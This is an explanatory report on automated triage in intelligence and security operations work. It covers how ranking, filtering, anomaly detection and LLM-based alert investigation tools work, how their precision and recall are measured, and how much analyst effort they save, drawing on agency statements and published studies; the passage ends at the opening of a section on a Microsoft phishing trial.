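# Automated triage in intelligence and security analysis: workload, missed signals and human oversight

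## What is automated triage in intelligence and security work?

Automated triage is the use of software to score, order, withhold or close incoming items before a person reads them, or without a person reading them at all. An item is anything that awaits an analyst's attention, such as a public tip to the FBI, an intercepted message, a satellite image, a name that matches a watchlist entry, or an alert about suspicious activity on a network. The word triage comes from battlefield medicine, where surgeons with more wounded than they could treat had to choose whom to treat first.

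*AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. With triage software, the analyst in turn delegates part of the first look to a program.

Agencies automate triage because of the volume of data. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems, takes in vast amounts of data every day. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel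 Data* reports defence officials' view that the US military's ability to collect data is outpacing its ability to turn that data into usable intelligence. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) added that autonomous weapons shorten the time in which intelligence is useful.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an office receives 100,000 items each day, that 10 of them matter, and that its analysts can read 500 in total. The office can only choose which 99,500 items to leave unread. One way to choose is to read items in order of arrival. If the 10 that matter turn up at random times, the first 500 items will contain on average 0.05 of them, so the office will find about one every twenty days and miss the other 199. Offices had better rules than that long before they had software. An experienced officer skimmed the headings, linguists took the messages in languages they knew,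 and reports from trusted sources went to the top of the pile. Those rules also left items unread, often with no record of which ones.

### Ranking, withholding and closing

Software can do three different things to the pile, and they differ most in what they leave for the analyst to see.

A ranking tool scores each item and sorts the queue by score, so the analyst starts with the highest priorities, but all 100,000 items stay in the list. She can see roughly how long the list is, and if a colleague mentions a name, she can look for it further down. On a quiet day she may read the first 700 items, but on an ordinary day everything after the first 500 goes unread.

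A tool that withholds items passes one to an analyst only if it scores above a threshold. The rest may sit in a database for years, where an analyst can find them if she knows what to search for, but nothing on her screen prompts her to search. If she finishes the queue with an hour to spare, it has no lower-scoring items left for her to review. Nothing in the queue shows her whether the tool withheld only rubbish or also withheld one of the ten items that matter.

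Closing an item goes further, because the tool records a judgement that the item is harmless or resolved and removes it from the backlog. The analyst may never see the item, and if she does, it appears as a finished case. The office counts it as handled in its statistics, and a colleague who finds it a month later may reasonably assume a person made the judgement.

Withholding and closing are both forms of filtering, because in either case no analyst normally reads the item. A single product may close the lowest-scoring items, withhold the next band and rank the rest. The term "discarded items" covers both the items that a tool filtered out and those it ranked so low that nobody reached them. The difference between the two groups matters only when somebody has time or a reason to look again.

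### How to measure a triage tool

Suppose the office in the example installs a tool that picks the 500 items for its analysts, and that 8 of the 10 items that matter are among them. The day then looks like this:

| | Items that matter | Items that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to analysts | 8 | 492 | 500 |
| Not passed on | 2 | 99,498 | 99,500 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of important items that the tool passes on, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of passed-on items that are important, here 8 of 500, or 1.6%. The 492 unimportant items that the tool passed to an analyst are false positives. The 2 important items it did not pass on are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are important, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%.

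The tool's precision is 1.6%, so 492 of the 500 items analysts read don't matter. Only 10 items in the whole day matter, and with a base rate that low, even a flawless tool that filled the same 500 places would reach a precision of just 2%. The tool finds 160 times as many of the items that matter as analysts would find by reading in order of arrival.

The office can move the threshold, but either direction has a drawback. If it raises the threshold until only 100 items pass, perhaps 6 of the 10 relevant items are among them, so precision rises to 6% and recall falls to 60%. If it lowers the threshold, recall can rise, but passing more than 500 items has no practical benefit because nobody has time to read the additional ones.

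Precision is also easier for an office to measure than recall. Analysts can calculate precision from the items they read. In the example, they opened 500 items and 8 were worth reading. Recall also depends on the two relevant items they never opened. The example assumes that there were two, but a real office has no list of the items it missed.

### Where agencies and companies use it now

Most of what the public knows about triage inside US intelligence comes from speeches by officials and essays by former officials. These sources explain what the tools are for but seldom how well they work, and several of the statements are about plans.

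The oldest use described here is the triage of intercepted speech and text. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security practitioners, describes the NSA's Human Language Technology program, which automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages. According to the article, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepted communications "and focus only on the relevant fraction". This is plausible, because machine translation lets other software search and score calls that no linguist on shift understands and that would otherwise go unused. But the article gives no figure for recall, the share of relevant communications that reach analysts, so it doesn't establish that the fraction they see is the relevant one. *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, from GovCIO Media & Research, describes NSA research on the same task with documents,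 where some pages in a large pile are important and others are completely irrelevant. In 2026, Imbordino said the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", and he expected analysts to evaluate disparate pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks that current methods can take.

In a document prepared to obtain NSA records, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued that the agency may use such tools to select new surveillance targets as well as to process intercepted calls and text, and that the public knows little about the effect on Americans whose messages it collects. If the NSA does use the tools to select targets, their scores affect whose messages it collects in the future as well as the order in which analysts read them.

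With imagery, the software looks for objects or changes in pictures and video so that people do not have to look through all of it. The Cipher Brief credits Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to military imagery, with changing the economics of this work. It cites Trey Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), for the view that machines increasingly do the video analysis that once took extensive manual effort. It also reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Luno is the NGA's programme for buying unclassified commercial analysis. In May 2026, the agency's head of commercial operations, Sandra Auchter, said that "85 to 90 percent" of the Luno contracts awarded by then use some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial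 Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. This is a share of contracts, so it does not show how many images people still look at.

The supply of images is likely to grow. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites over the last several years, and its officials say this growth will exceed what human operators can effectively manage (NRO, 2026). They were referring to operating the satellites, but more satellites presumably also produce more images to examine.

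Open-source material, meaning news, social media and other information that anyone can lawfully obtain, raises the same difficulty, though it is not secret. Eric Miller, an adviser at the DIA, described the problem as how to sift "tens of millions" of pieces of data, according to an ExecutiveBiz article promoting an industry event. The best-known tool is OSIRIS, which the CIA built. ExecutiveBiz reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it. OSIRIS uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can read, summarise and judge items written in ordinary language. It gives analysts summaries and a chatbot they can question. Jennifer Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, called OSIRIS the most vivid example of the agency's use of AI for "content triage, translation, and transcription". A CIA official told Fortune (2024) that the agency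 uses LLMs mainly for summarisation, because no open-source analyst could digest everything it collects in a day.

A summary can act as a filter. An analyst who reads a one-page summary of 5,000 articles does not see the articles that contributed nothing to it or the details omitted from the rest. The originals are still available, as they are when a tool withholds items, and she will open them if something in the summary prompts her to. The CIA official told Fortune that analysts do look into the specifics afterwards and must be able to explain the data they cite. This protects the claims in a finished report, but it does less to recover an article left out of the summary, because nobody cites it.

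The CIA now plans to put assistants of this kind into analysts' ordinary software. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would triage material, flag trends for analysts to review, and help with drafting and editing, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. He also said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described that report as written with no human involvement. If that description is accurate, no analyst chose which items went into the report, and the line between sorting and thinking is less clear than Ellis suggested.

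Cybersecurity overlaps partly with intelligence work. The FBI's new cyber strategy, quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, commits the bureau to AI tools that will "triage large datasets" and prioritise victim notifications. A ranking would therefore affect who hears first that hackers have broken in. Imbordino's directorate at the NSA does both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, and he does not say in his remarks which he expects to gain more.

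Outside government, the typical user is a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates security alerts. Detection software on laptops, servers and mail systems raises an alert when activity matches a known attack pattern or is unusual, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program that suddenly encrypts many files. The alerts collect in a queue. An analyst opens one, checks the surrounding records, and either closes it as harmless or passes it on for a fuller investigation. Triage tools rank that queue, merge duplicates and close alerts that resemble earlier harmless ones. Newer tools use LLMs to do some of the checking and write up the result.

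### Why so much of the evidence comes from SOCs

In the remarks reported above, none of the intelligence officials gave an error rate for any tool. Companies and academic researchers do publish measurements from SOCs, where analysts can check whether an alert was right. When an alert flags a strange login, the analyst can call the employee, inspect the laptop or read the server's logs, and she often has an answer within hours. A busy SOC therefore builds up thousands of alerts with verdicts, which researchers can use to test a tool. Some of these verdicts are wrong, because intruders can stay hidden for months behind alerts that an analyst closed as harmless. Many of the published figures also come from firms that sell the tools.

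The significance of an intelligence item may not become clear for years. For example, an unknown man might mention a town and a date in an intercepted call. He may be discussing a family visit, or the call may be a weak signal, an item that means little on its own and becomes significant only when combined with others, which may not exist yet. The agency usually cannot phone the man or inspect his laptop, and he may be trying to sound ordinary. An analyst who marks the call as unimportant is therefore recording an opinion, which a tool trained on her mark will learn.

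The material also differs between the two fields. SOC alerts arrive in standard formats from sensors on the organisation's own machines, and a detector has already flagged each one as suspicious. They are also repetitive, and the same rule may fire thousands of times on the same harmless backup program, so earlier verdicts are a good guide to new alerts. Intercepts and tips come in many languages and from sources that vary in honesty, and the most important item may be unlike anything on file.

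Results from SOCs therefore apply unevenly to intelligence work. A recall figure measured on corporate alerts is a poor guide to recall on intercepted calls, because the items and the criteria for what matters are different. Savings in reading time probably transfer somewhat better where the routine steps are alike, such as merging duplicates or looking up an address. Findings about people may transfer best. Automation bias, for example, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. An intelligence analyst with a long queue has much the same reasons to do this as a SOC analyst, but is less likely to find out afterwards that she was wrong.

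## How do the tools decide what an analyst sees first?

Triage tools differ mainly in where an item's score or category comes from. It may come from a rule written by a person, what analysts did with similar items, how unusual the item is, its links to other items, or a language model's investigation. Each method tends to give a low score to a different kind of important item.

An office often runs several methods one after another. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and divided the methods into four stages: filtering alerts before they reach the queue, ranking those that remain, grouping related alerts, and helping analysts with generative AI. Each stage normally receives only what the previous one let through. If a filter closes an alert on Monday, the grouping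 software may be unable to connect it to a Thursday alert that would have explained it. The survey also graded the evidence and found that only a small part of its 87 core studies tested a tool in a working SOC, while many of the others used public datasets or simulations.

### Fixed rules and name matching

The simplest tool is a list of conditions that a person wrote in advance. The software checks an item's fields, such as its sender, language or file type, against the list and outputs whether they match, often with a fixed priority. Wazuh, a free program that collects security alerts, gives each detection rule a numerical level. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treated levels 0 to 6 as low priority, 7 to 11 as medium, 12 to 14 as high and 15 or more as critical. An alert about the payroll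 server therefore starts with the same priority as one from the same rule about a spare laptop, unless somebody writes a separate rule for the server.

Name matching is a rule that allows for differences in spelling. The software compares each name in an item with the names on a watchlist and calculates how alike they are. One common measure counts the single-letter changes that turn one name into the other. Mohammed becomes Muhammad with two changes in eight letters, a similarity of 75%. Maria becomes Marta with one change in five letters, a similarity of 80%. An office that sets its threshold at 78% would withhold the first match and pass on the second, although only the first pair are spellings of the same name. Lowering the threshold to 70% would let the Muhammad match through, along with many more false matches. A date of birth helps to tell people apart, if the item contains one.

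Rules miss items that their author did not foresee, such as a message from a known suspect's new phone or an attack that avoids every listed pattern. They also miss items that someone chose to silence. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded SOC analysts write blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. But an analyst can read a rule and see exactly why it passed or stopped an item, which is harder with the other methods.

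### Selection at GCHQ

*Privacy and Security*, a 2015 report by the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, describes how rules of this kind work at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It is eleven years old, and the published version omits most of the figures, but it covers the data's whole route from the cable to the analyst's screen.

GCHQ selected channels before it scored any messages. The core of the internet was made up of about 100,000 channels, which the Committee calls bearers. GCHQ could reach a small percentage of them and could process only a fraction of those at any one time. It surveyed channels for a few seconds or minutes and chose the ones most likely to carry something of intelligence value, so messages on other channels never entered the system.

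On the chosen channels, one major system compared the traffic with a list of identifiers for known targets, collected every communication that matched and automatically discarded the rest. Analysts still had more than they could read, so they carried out what the Committee calls a "triage" process, and nobody looked at the vast majority of what was collected. The Committee found this striking because GCHQ already knew that these communications related to specific targets.

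Another system worked on fewer channels. It first applied rules for which kinds of traffic to include or discard, and these removed most of the traffic. Automated searches then looked for combinations of three or four criteria to find the communications most likely to matter, which also reduced false positives. The results appeared as a table, and the analyst used the information in it to decide which items to open. The Committee compares this to a page of web search results, of which a user opens only a few. It does not say how GCHQ ordered the table. The software may have ranked the items by putting the most promising first, or it may have left the analyst to rank them from a short description of each message.

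Analysts could examine only the communications that a search had returned. They could set up additional tailored searches, but the system did not let them search freely. The Committee presents this restriction as a safeguard, and it does stop analysts from browsing through strangers' messages. It also stops them from following a hunch to a message that the rules missed. If a search required three criteria and a message met two, the message did not appear. Weak signals are likely to be missed this way because each meets few criteria on its own.

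### Learning from analysts' past decisions

A classifier learns to score items from labelled examples. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette describe one that imitates analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025). Two of the three work for Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' systems and uses AACT in its own SOC.

When an alert arrives, AACT looks up its type and the users, machines and programs that it names. It then calculates how often analysts have recently investigated alerts of that type:

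investigation rate = alerts of this type that analysts investigated ÷ alerts of this type that analysts resolved

AACT calculates how often analysts investigated earlier alerts of the same type or about the same user account. Suppose a new "unfamiliar sign-in" alert arrives, and analysts investigated 10 of the 200 such alerts they resolved in the past 30 days. That 5% rate suggests that the new alert is probably harmless. But if they also investigated three of the last four alerts about the same user account, the 75% rate makes the new alert look more serious. AACT calculates these rates over the past day, week and 30 days, both for the individual customer and across all customers. It also measures how long ago this type of alert last appeared.

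A statistical model combines these figures with fixed details of the alert to produce a score. If the score for "malicious" falls below a threshold, AACT can close the alert without showing it to anyone. It ranks the others, and every decision analysts make on them updates the rates. The tool can therefore react to a new trend without retraining, and an analyst can see which earlier decisions raised or lowered a score.

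The researchers trained and tested AACT on 1,202,868 alerts from six months, of which analysts had investigated 161,886 (13.5%). In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. Few studies offer results from a working SOC, but these come from the company that built the tool. They also measure agreement with analysts, because Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst leaves it out of an investigation. A threat that the analysts overlooked would therefore count as a correct closure.

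The queue at Sophos was also fairly easy to sort. Other software had already removed duplicates and applied filtering rules, and about one alert in seven became part of an investigation. In a large SOC whose figures Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, because not every investigation uncovers an attack, but a miss rate measured at Sophos would poorly predict the miss rate at the large SOC.

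AACT relies on analysts' past decisions, and some types of alert have very few. The dataset contained 4,002 types, of which 2,246 made up 99.8% of alerts. The other 1,756 types shared roughly 2,400 alerts, or one or two each in six months. Some of these rare types were just badly formatted titles, but a new method of attack would also appear as a type with no history. When AACT has no past decisions for a type or an account, it sets the rate to zero, the same rate as for a type that analysts have dismissed every time. Other inputs, such as the time since the type last appeared and the rates at other customers, can still distinguish the two cases. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical estimate would be more principled than using zero.

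Analysts probably miss threats more often when the alert is a familiar one. If an intruder copies files in a way that sets off the same alert as a nightly backup, months of harmless backups lower the alert's score.

### The FBI tip line

The FBI's public tip line also scores items before a person deals with them, but these are phone calls and messages in ordinary language. The bureau's director, Kash Patel, described the process in a May 2026 opinion article, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). Software transcribes each call, drafts a summary of the threat, and searches a database for similar complaints. Every tip then receives a "lead value", meant to draw examiners' attention to the most threatening calls.

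Patel's description omits how the software calculates the value. Each step can lose information. If the transcript has a surname wrong, the summary repeats the error and the search for related complaints may find nothing. The search can help with weak signals, because a vague remark about a school matters more if another caller has named the same school, but it doesn't help with a true warning that resembles no other complaint. A caller who speaks calmly and gives few details might score below an angry caller who describes a threat at length, although the FBI has published no test that would show whether this happens.

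FBI officials described using AI to help process tips in 2024, before Patel took over, which contradicts his statement that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived. In June, Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the cyber division, said that a person took down each tip and flagged it one way or another, and that language software then checked the synopsis for anything the person had missed (The Washington Times, 2024). In October, Jacqueline Maguire, then the FBI's chief AI officer, said that the tip line received 4,000 to 5,000 calls and emails a day and that AI helped staff triage the calls. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, she added that staff could use AI to flag tips that colleagues had handled differently from similar ones. "We continue to have a human assess every tip," she said.

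The software Kaiser described re-read tips after a person had judged them, so it could only add to what people found. If it gave a dangerous tip a low score, the person's judgement still stood. But when a lead value sets the order before an examiner starts, a low score delays the tip or, on a busy day, leaves it unread. The FBI may still do both, and the later check could then catch some errors in the earlier score.

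The effect of a tip's lead value depends on whether a person at the FBI still assesses every tip. If examiners reach the whole list, a low score only makes a tip wait longer. If they stop partway down, no one assesses the tips below that point. Patel says the bureau is not replacing people, but he also told the broadcaster Sean Hannity that people working without the software would never get through all the tips. He credits the software with stopping a planned school massacre in North Carolina. That would be one serious tip that scored high, and the case doesn't show how many serious tips scored low.

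### Unusual items and related items

Anomaly detection scores each new item by how far it departs from a record of ordinary activity, and the strangest items score highest. It does not need analysts' past decisions, which are of little use against an attack that no analyst has seen before. One technique, the isolation forest, repeatedly divides a collection of alerts at random points, such as a certain hour or file size. An unusual alert gets a high score because it takes fewer divisions to separate from the rest than an alert that resembles thousands of others.

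Turcotte and colleagues also describe tools such as NoDoze, which map which programs on a computer started which others and which files each one opened. NoDoze scores a chain of events by how rare its links are. Word processors commonly open documents, but they rarely start a command window that then contacts an unknown server, so that chain moves up the queue.

Anomaly detectors give low scores to important items that look ordinary. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours and reads the files that the real employee reads every day does little that is unusual. If he was already inside when the software recorded what was normal, it will have included his behaviour. Anomaly detectors also produce many false positives, since most unusual events have an innocent explanation, such as a new job or a holiday abroad. Used alongside a classifier like AACT, an anomaly detector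 can flag new types of attack for which the classifier has no history, but it will also send analysts many unusual but harmless events.

Grouping software links items that share a person, machine, place or time and scores them together, so that an analyst can read them as one case. DeepCase, which Turcotte and colleagues used as a comparison for AACT, examines sequences of alerts, estimates which alerts belong together, and collects similar sequences into clusters. Once an analyst labels a cluster, the software can apply that label to later sequences that resemble it. Grouping is the method best suited to weak signals, because three alerts that mean little separately may together form a recognisable attack. It can still miss an alert that shares nothing with the others, or one that falls into a cluster labelled harmless.

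Grouped alerts still have to be ranked, and a test in *CT0* (2026) shows how poorly a ranking can perform. The test grouped nearly 1.59 million recorded alerts from six environments by machine, alert signature and five-minute window. This produced 47,064 groups, of which about a quarter could be reviewed. The quarter selected by a language model's ranking contained only 6.0% of the groups that belonged to labelled attacks, compared with 42.4% for a ranking by alert count alone.

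A random choice of a quarter of the groups would have kept about 25% of the attack groups, so the model did much worse than chance. It had very little information to use, because the groups reduced to 181 distinct descriptions made of signatures and rough counts. The simple count did better, probably because these attacks set off many alerts. It still left more than half of the attack groups outside the top quarter, and it would rank an intrusion that set off a single alert near the bottom.

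### Language models that investigate

An LLM can assess an item from its wording, without a rule for that case or a history of similar ones. Rieger and colleagues, at the universities of Gloucestershire and Chester, tested how well LLMs do this when given only the alert. They ran simulated attacks and harmless activity on six virtual machines and selected 178 of the resulting alerts, 104 from attacks and 74 false alarms. They gave eight general-purpose models one alert at a time, with a two-sentence instruction to classify it as genuine or false and assign it a priority.

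GPT-4o identified 98 of the 104 attacks but also flagged more than 70% of the false alarms. GPT-4.5 Preview identified 97 and flagged 34% of the false alarms. A linear support vector machine, a much older and cheaper type of classifier, had the best balance of precision and recall. It had an advantage because the researchers trained it on alerts from the same lab and gave the LLMs no examples.

The models' priority ratings were less accurate. GPT-4.1 rated 16 of the 30 high- or critical-priority alerts as medium or low, so an office that ordered its queue by those ratings would place serious alerts too far down. GPT-4o mini underrated only five of the 30, but it rated about half of all 178 alerts as high or critical, and nearly three in four of those ratings were too high.

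Rieger and colleagues conclude that LLMs remain unreliable for prioritisation, but their test measured only how well the models matched the Wazuh rule level, which it treated as the correct priority. Only 42 of the 178 alerts had a level above low, so at least 62 of the 104 attack alerts counted as low priority. Rating one of those attacks as urgent lowered a model's score. The results show that the models' ratings differed from the rule levels, but not which an experienced analyst would have agreed with. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

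A human analyst would not judge from the alert alone. She would look at the surrounding logs, and Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a workflow in which an LLM does the same. The three work at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their workflow has these steps:

1. A fixed query counts the events in the logs and lists the most frequent alert types and network addresses.
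2. The LLM reads this overview and the alert, and chooses up to four further queries from a menu. It can write one query of its own, and it must also search the text logs for keywords.
3. Ordinary software runs the queries and returns at most five rows for each.
4. The LLM summarises the evidence and gives a confidence score.
5. A fresh call to the LLM reads the summary and answers "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asks for one more round.

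The researchers invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with 30 minutes of web server logs from a recorded attack, and separately with 30 minutes from a quiet period. Four small models each classified each case 100 times. For comparison, they also classified the alert using only its text and the overview. The table gives the percentages of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

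| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, full workflow | Quiet period, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

No model recognised the attack from the overview alone in any of its 100 attempts. With the workflow, the average recognition rate rose to 93%. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models had at first called the attack benign, but their figures show this only for Gemma and for about a third of Qwen's runs. The other two models almost always answered "uncertain". The difference matters because an office could close the benign cases automatically and send the uncertain ones to an analyst. GPT-5-mini would have closed no cases, with or without the workflow. But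 with the workflow, its answers ranked every attack run above every quiet one, which is all a ranking tool needs to do.

The improvement is large, but all hundred runs used the same logs from a single attack, so they measure how consistent a model's verdicts are on that one case. The workflow also gave the models evidence that the overview lacked, so part of the gain comes from better information rather than from structure. The attack was also easy to notice, with 286 failed logins for one user. Several of the queries list the most frequent addresses or alert types. A single successful login from an address that occurs only once might not appear on any of those lists, and the model that gives the verdict receives only the summary.

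*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation among several LLM agents. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, which sells security software. One agent reads the alert and sends it to one or more of seven workflows for activity such as unusual logins, new user accounts or file access. A separate agent for each workflow queries the company's records and applies a set test. The test for impossible travel, for example, checks for two logins more than 500 miles apart in less time than anyone could travel between them. A final agent combines the findings and writes a report. If any workflow finds cause for concern, the alert goes to an analyst.

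Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single LLM that could use the same query tools, testing both on alerts from real company SOCs. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when both are perfect. For alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single LLM. Its reported false positive rate was also lower, at 14.2% compared with 24.9%. However, CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single LLM, and processed more than five times as much text.

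The paper does not report recall separately, and an F1 of 0.78 fits any recall from 64% to 100%, depending on precision. The false positive rate is also hard to interpret, because the paper says it "is computed on non-actionable predictions". Taken literally, that would describe alerts that the system wrongly dismissed.

Two features of CORTEX could lead analysts to miss weak signals. It labels alerts with insufficient evidence "Undetermined" and groups them with those that need no action, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues would send their uncertain cases to a person. In the test, the agents also kept no memory between alerts, so they could search the logs for related activity but could not recall a similar doubtful alert from an hour earlier.

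How well such agents work depends on whether they search the right data. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark, SIABench, gives the model a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so it does not test whether the model can choose what to retrieve. The paper's own benchmark gives the model one alert and a live log system to search, which is closer to an analyst's job.

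LLM agents therefore tend to underrate an item when its significance lies in records they did not retrieve. This can happen even when they give no verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that researchers built inside a working SOC after watching analysts repeatedly collect the same kinds of evidence from several systems. The assistant gathers the evidence and drafts the report, and the analyst decides. The analyst can reject the assistant's reasoning if the evidence points elsewhere, but the draft may look complete even if the assistant never queried the server that mattered.

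## How much analyst work do the tools save?

A triage tool can save work by shortening the time an analyst spends on each item or by reducing the number of items she reads. In the measurements below, which come from corporate and university security operations centers (SOCs) and from experiments with security alerts, reducing the number of items saves much more work. The saving therefore depends mostly on how many items an office is willing to leave unread.

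Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst reached a decision. In the hypothetical office that receives 100,000 items a day and reads 500, this rate is 99.5% without triage software. With a triage tool, the analysts will still read 500 items a day, so they will not work fewer hours, but more of the items they read will matter. An office that normally finishes its queue can use the tool to save hours instead. Because the rate counts only analysts' decisions, an alert that software closes still counts as uninvestigated. AACT closed 61% of the alerts it processed at Sophos, so by this measure it saved time by leaving those alerts uninvestigated.

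### What an unfiltered queue costs

The best-known figure for wasted effort in SOCs comes from the title of *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% was one lead analyst's impression of his own SOC's alarms, and he added, "but we still have to look at them". The survey answers varied widely. One respondent said that one in every 100 alerts he investigated was a real threat, while another put it at 50 in every 200. Still, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

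The interviewees also distinguished false alarms from what one called "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly finds what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate reason. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Another SOC investigated a flood of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

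Benign triggers are good candidates for automation because they recur, but to recognise them the software needs local information about what the customer sells, when its staff work and which machines have changed. This information can be hard to get in government work. An analyst whose SOC served public bodies said that some customers classify their network diagrams, so analysts may never see them. A triage tool would need access to the same information, and an intelligence agency that keeps its information in separate compartments might refuse to grant that access.

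Part of the workload comes from fear rather than from detection. An engineer at one of the SOCs that monitored other organisations' networks under contract said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. Better software won't remove that fear if analysts still get the blame for any alarm the software closes.

"Alert fatigue" usually means the loss of attention that follows from too many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues express it as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus her accuracy after a given number of hours. The interviews describe tedium and growing distrust of alarms, but they can't provide either accuracy figure.

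*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether a higher false alarm rate makes people slower or less accurate. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 simulated alarms, each about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. A reference guide listed travel times and innocent explanations, such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere. For one group, 25 of the alarms were false (50%), and for the other, 43 were false (86%). The volunteers weren't told the rate and received no feedback. The table gives the median results for the 51 volunteers whose answers the researchers kept.

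| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Much of the fall in precision follows from the mix of alarms, though Layman and Roden treat it as a fall in performance. Suppose an analyst escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. If she sees 25 of each, she escalates on average 20 true and 5 false alarms, a precision of 80%. If she sees 7 true and 43 false, she escalates on average 5.6 true and 8.6 false alarms, and her precision drops to 39% although her judgement has not changed. The two groups judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, which fits this explanation.

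The extra time is better evidence that frequent false alarms slow people down. Participants in the 86% group took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. They may have been less sure what a true alarm looked like because they had seen so few. But false alarms may also take longer to check, and the researchers did not compare how long the two kinds took.

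Even if the false alarm rate explains the whole difference in time per alarm, that difference saves much less work than a shorter list does. Suppose a filter removes 36 of the 43 false alarms and none of the true ones, which leaves 14 alarms, half of them true. At 21.4 seconds per alarm, the work falls from 17.8 minutes to 5.0. If the analyst also speeds up to 15.6 seconds per alarm, it falls to 3.6 minutes. About nine tenths of the saving comes from having fewer alarms to read.

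The experiment found no significant fall in the share of true alarms that people caught, although the 86% group averaged 69%, compared with 78% in the other group. *Characterizing Human Performance*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security laboratory, reports that analysts do develop a "no threat" bias when false alarms are frequent. Layman and Roden suggest that both findings could hold if the effect appears only when true alarms are very rare, because an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found a loss of detection only when 99% of the items were harmless. True alarms are that rare in many real queues. The Wilmington sessions also lasted only about an hour, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the results are weak evidence of how well analysts detect threats in the sixth hour of a shift.

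### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most informative test of a triage tool concerns phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money or to install harmful software. Large companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts must sort through them, though most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that labels each reported email malicious or harmless and briefly explains why. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested how the agent changes analysts' work.

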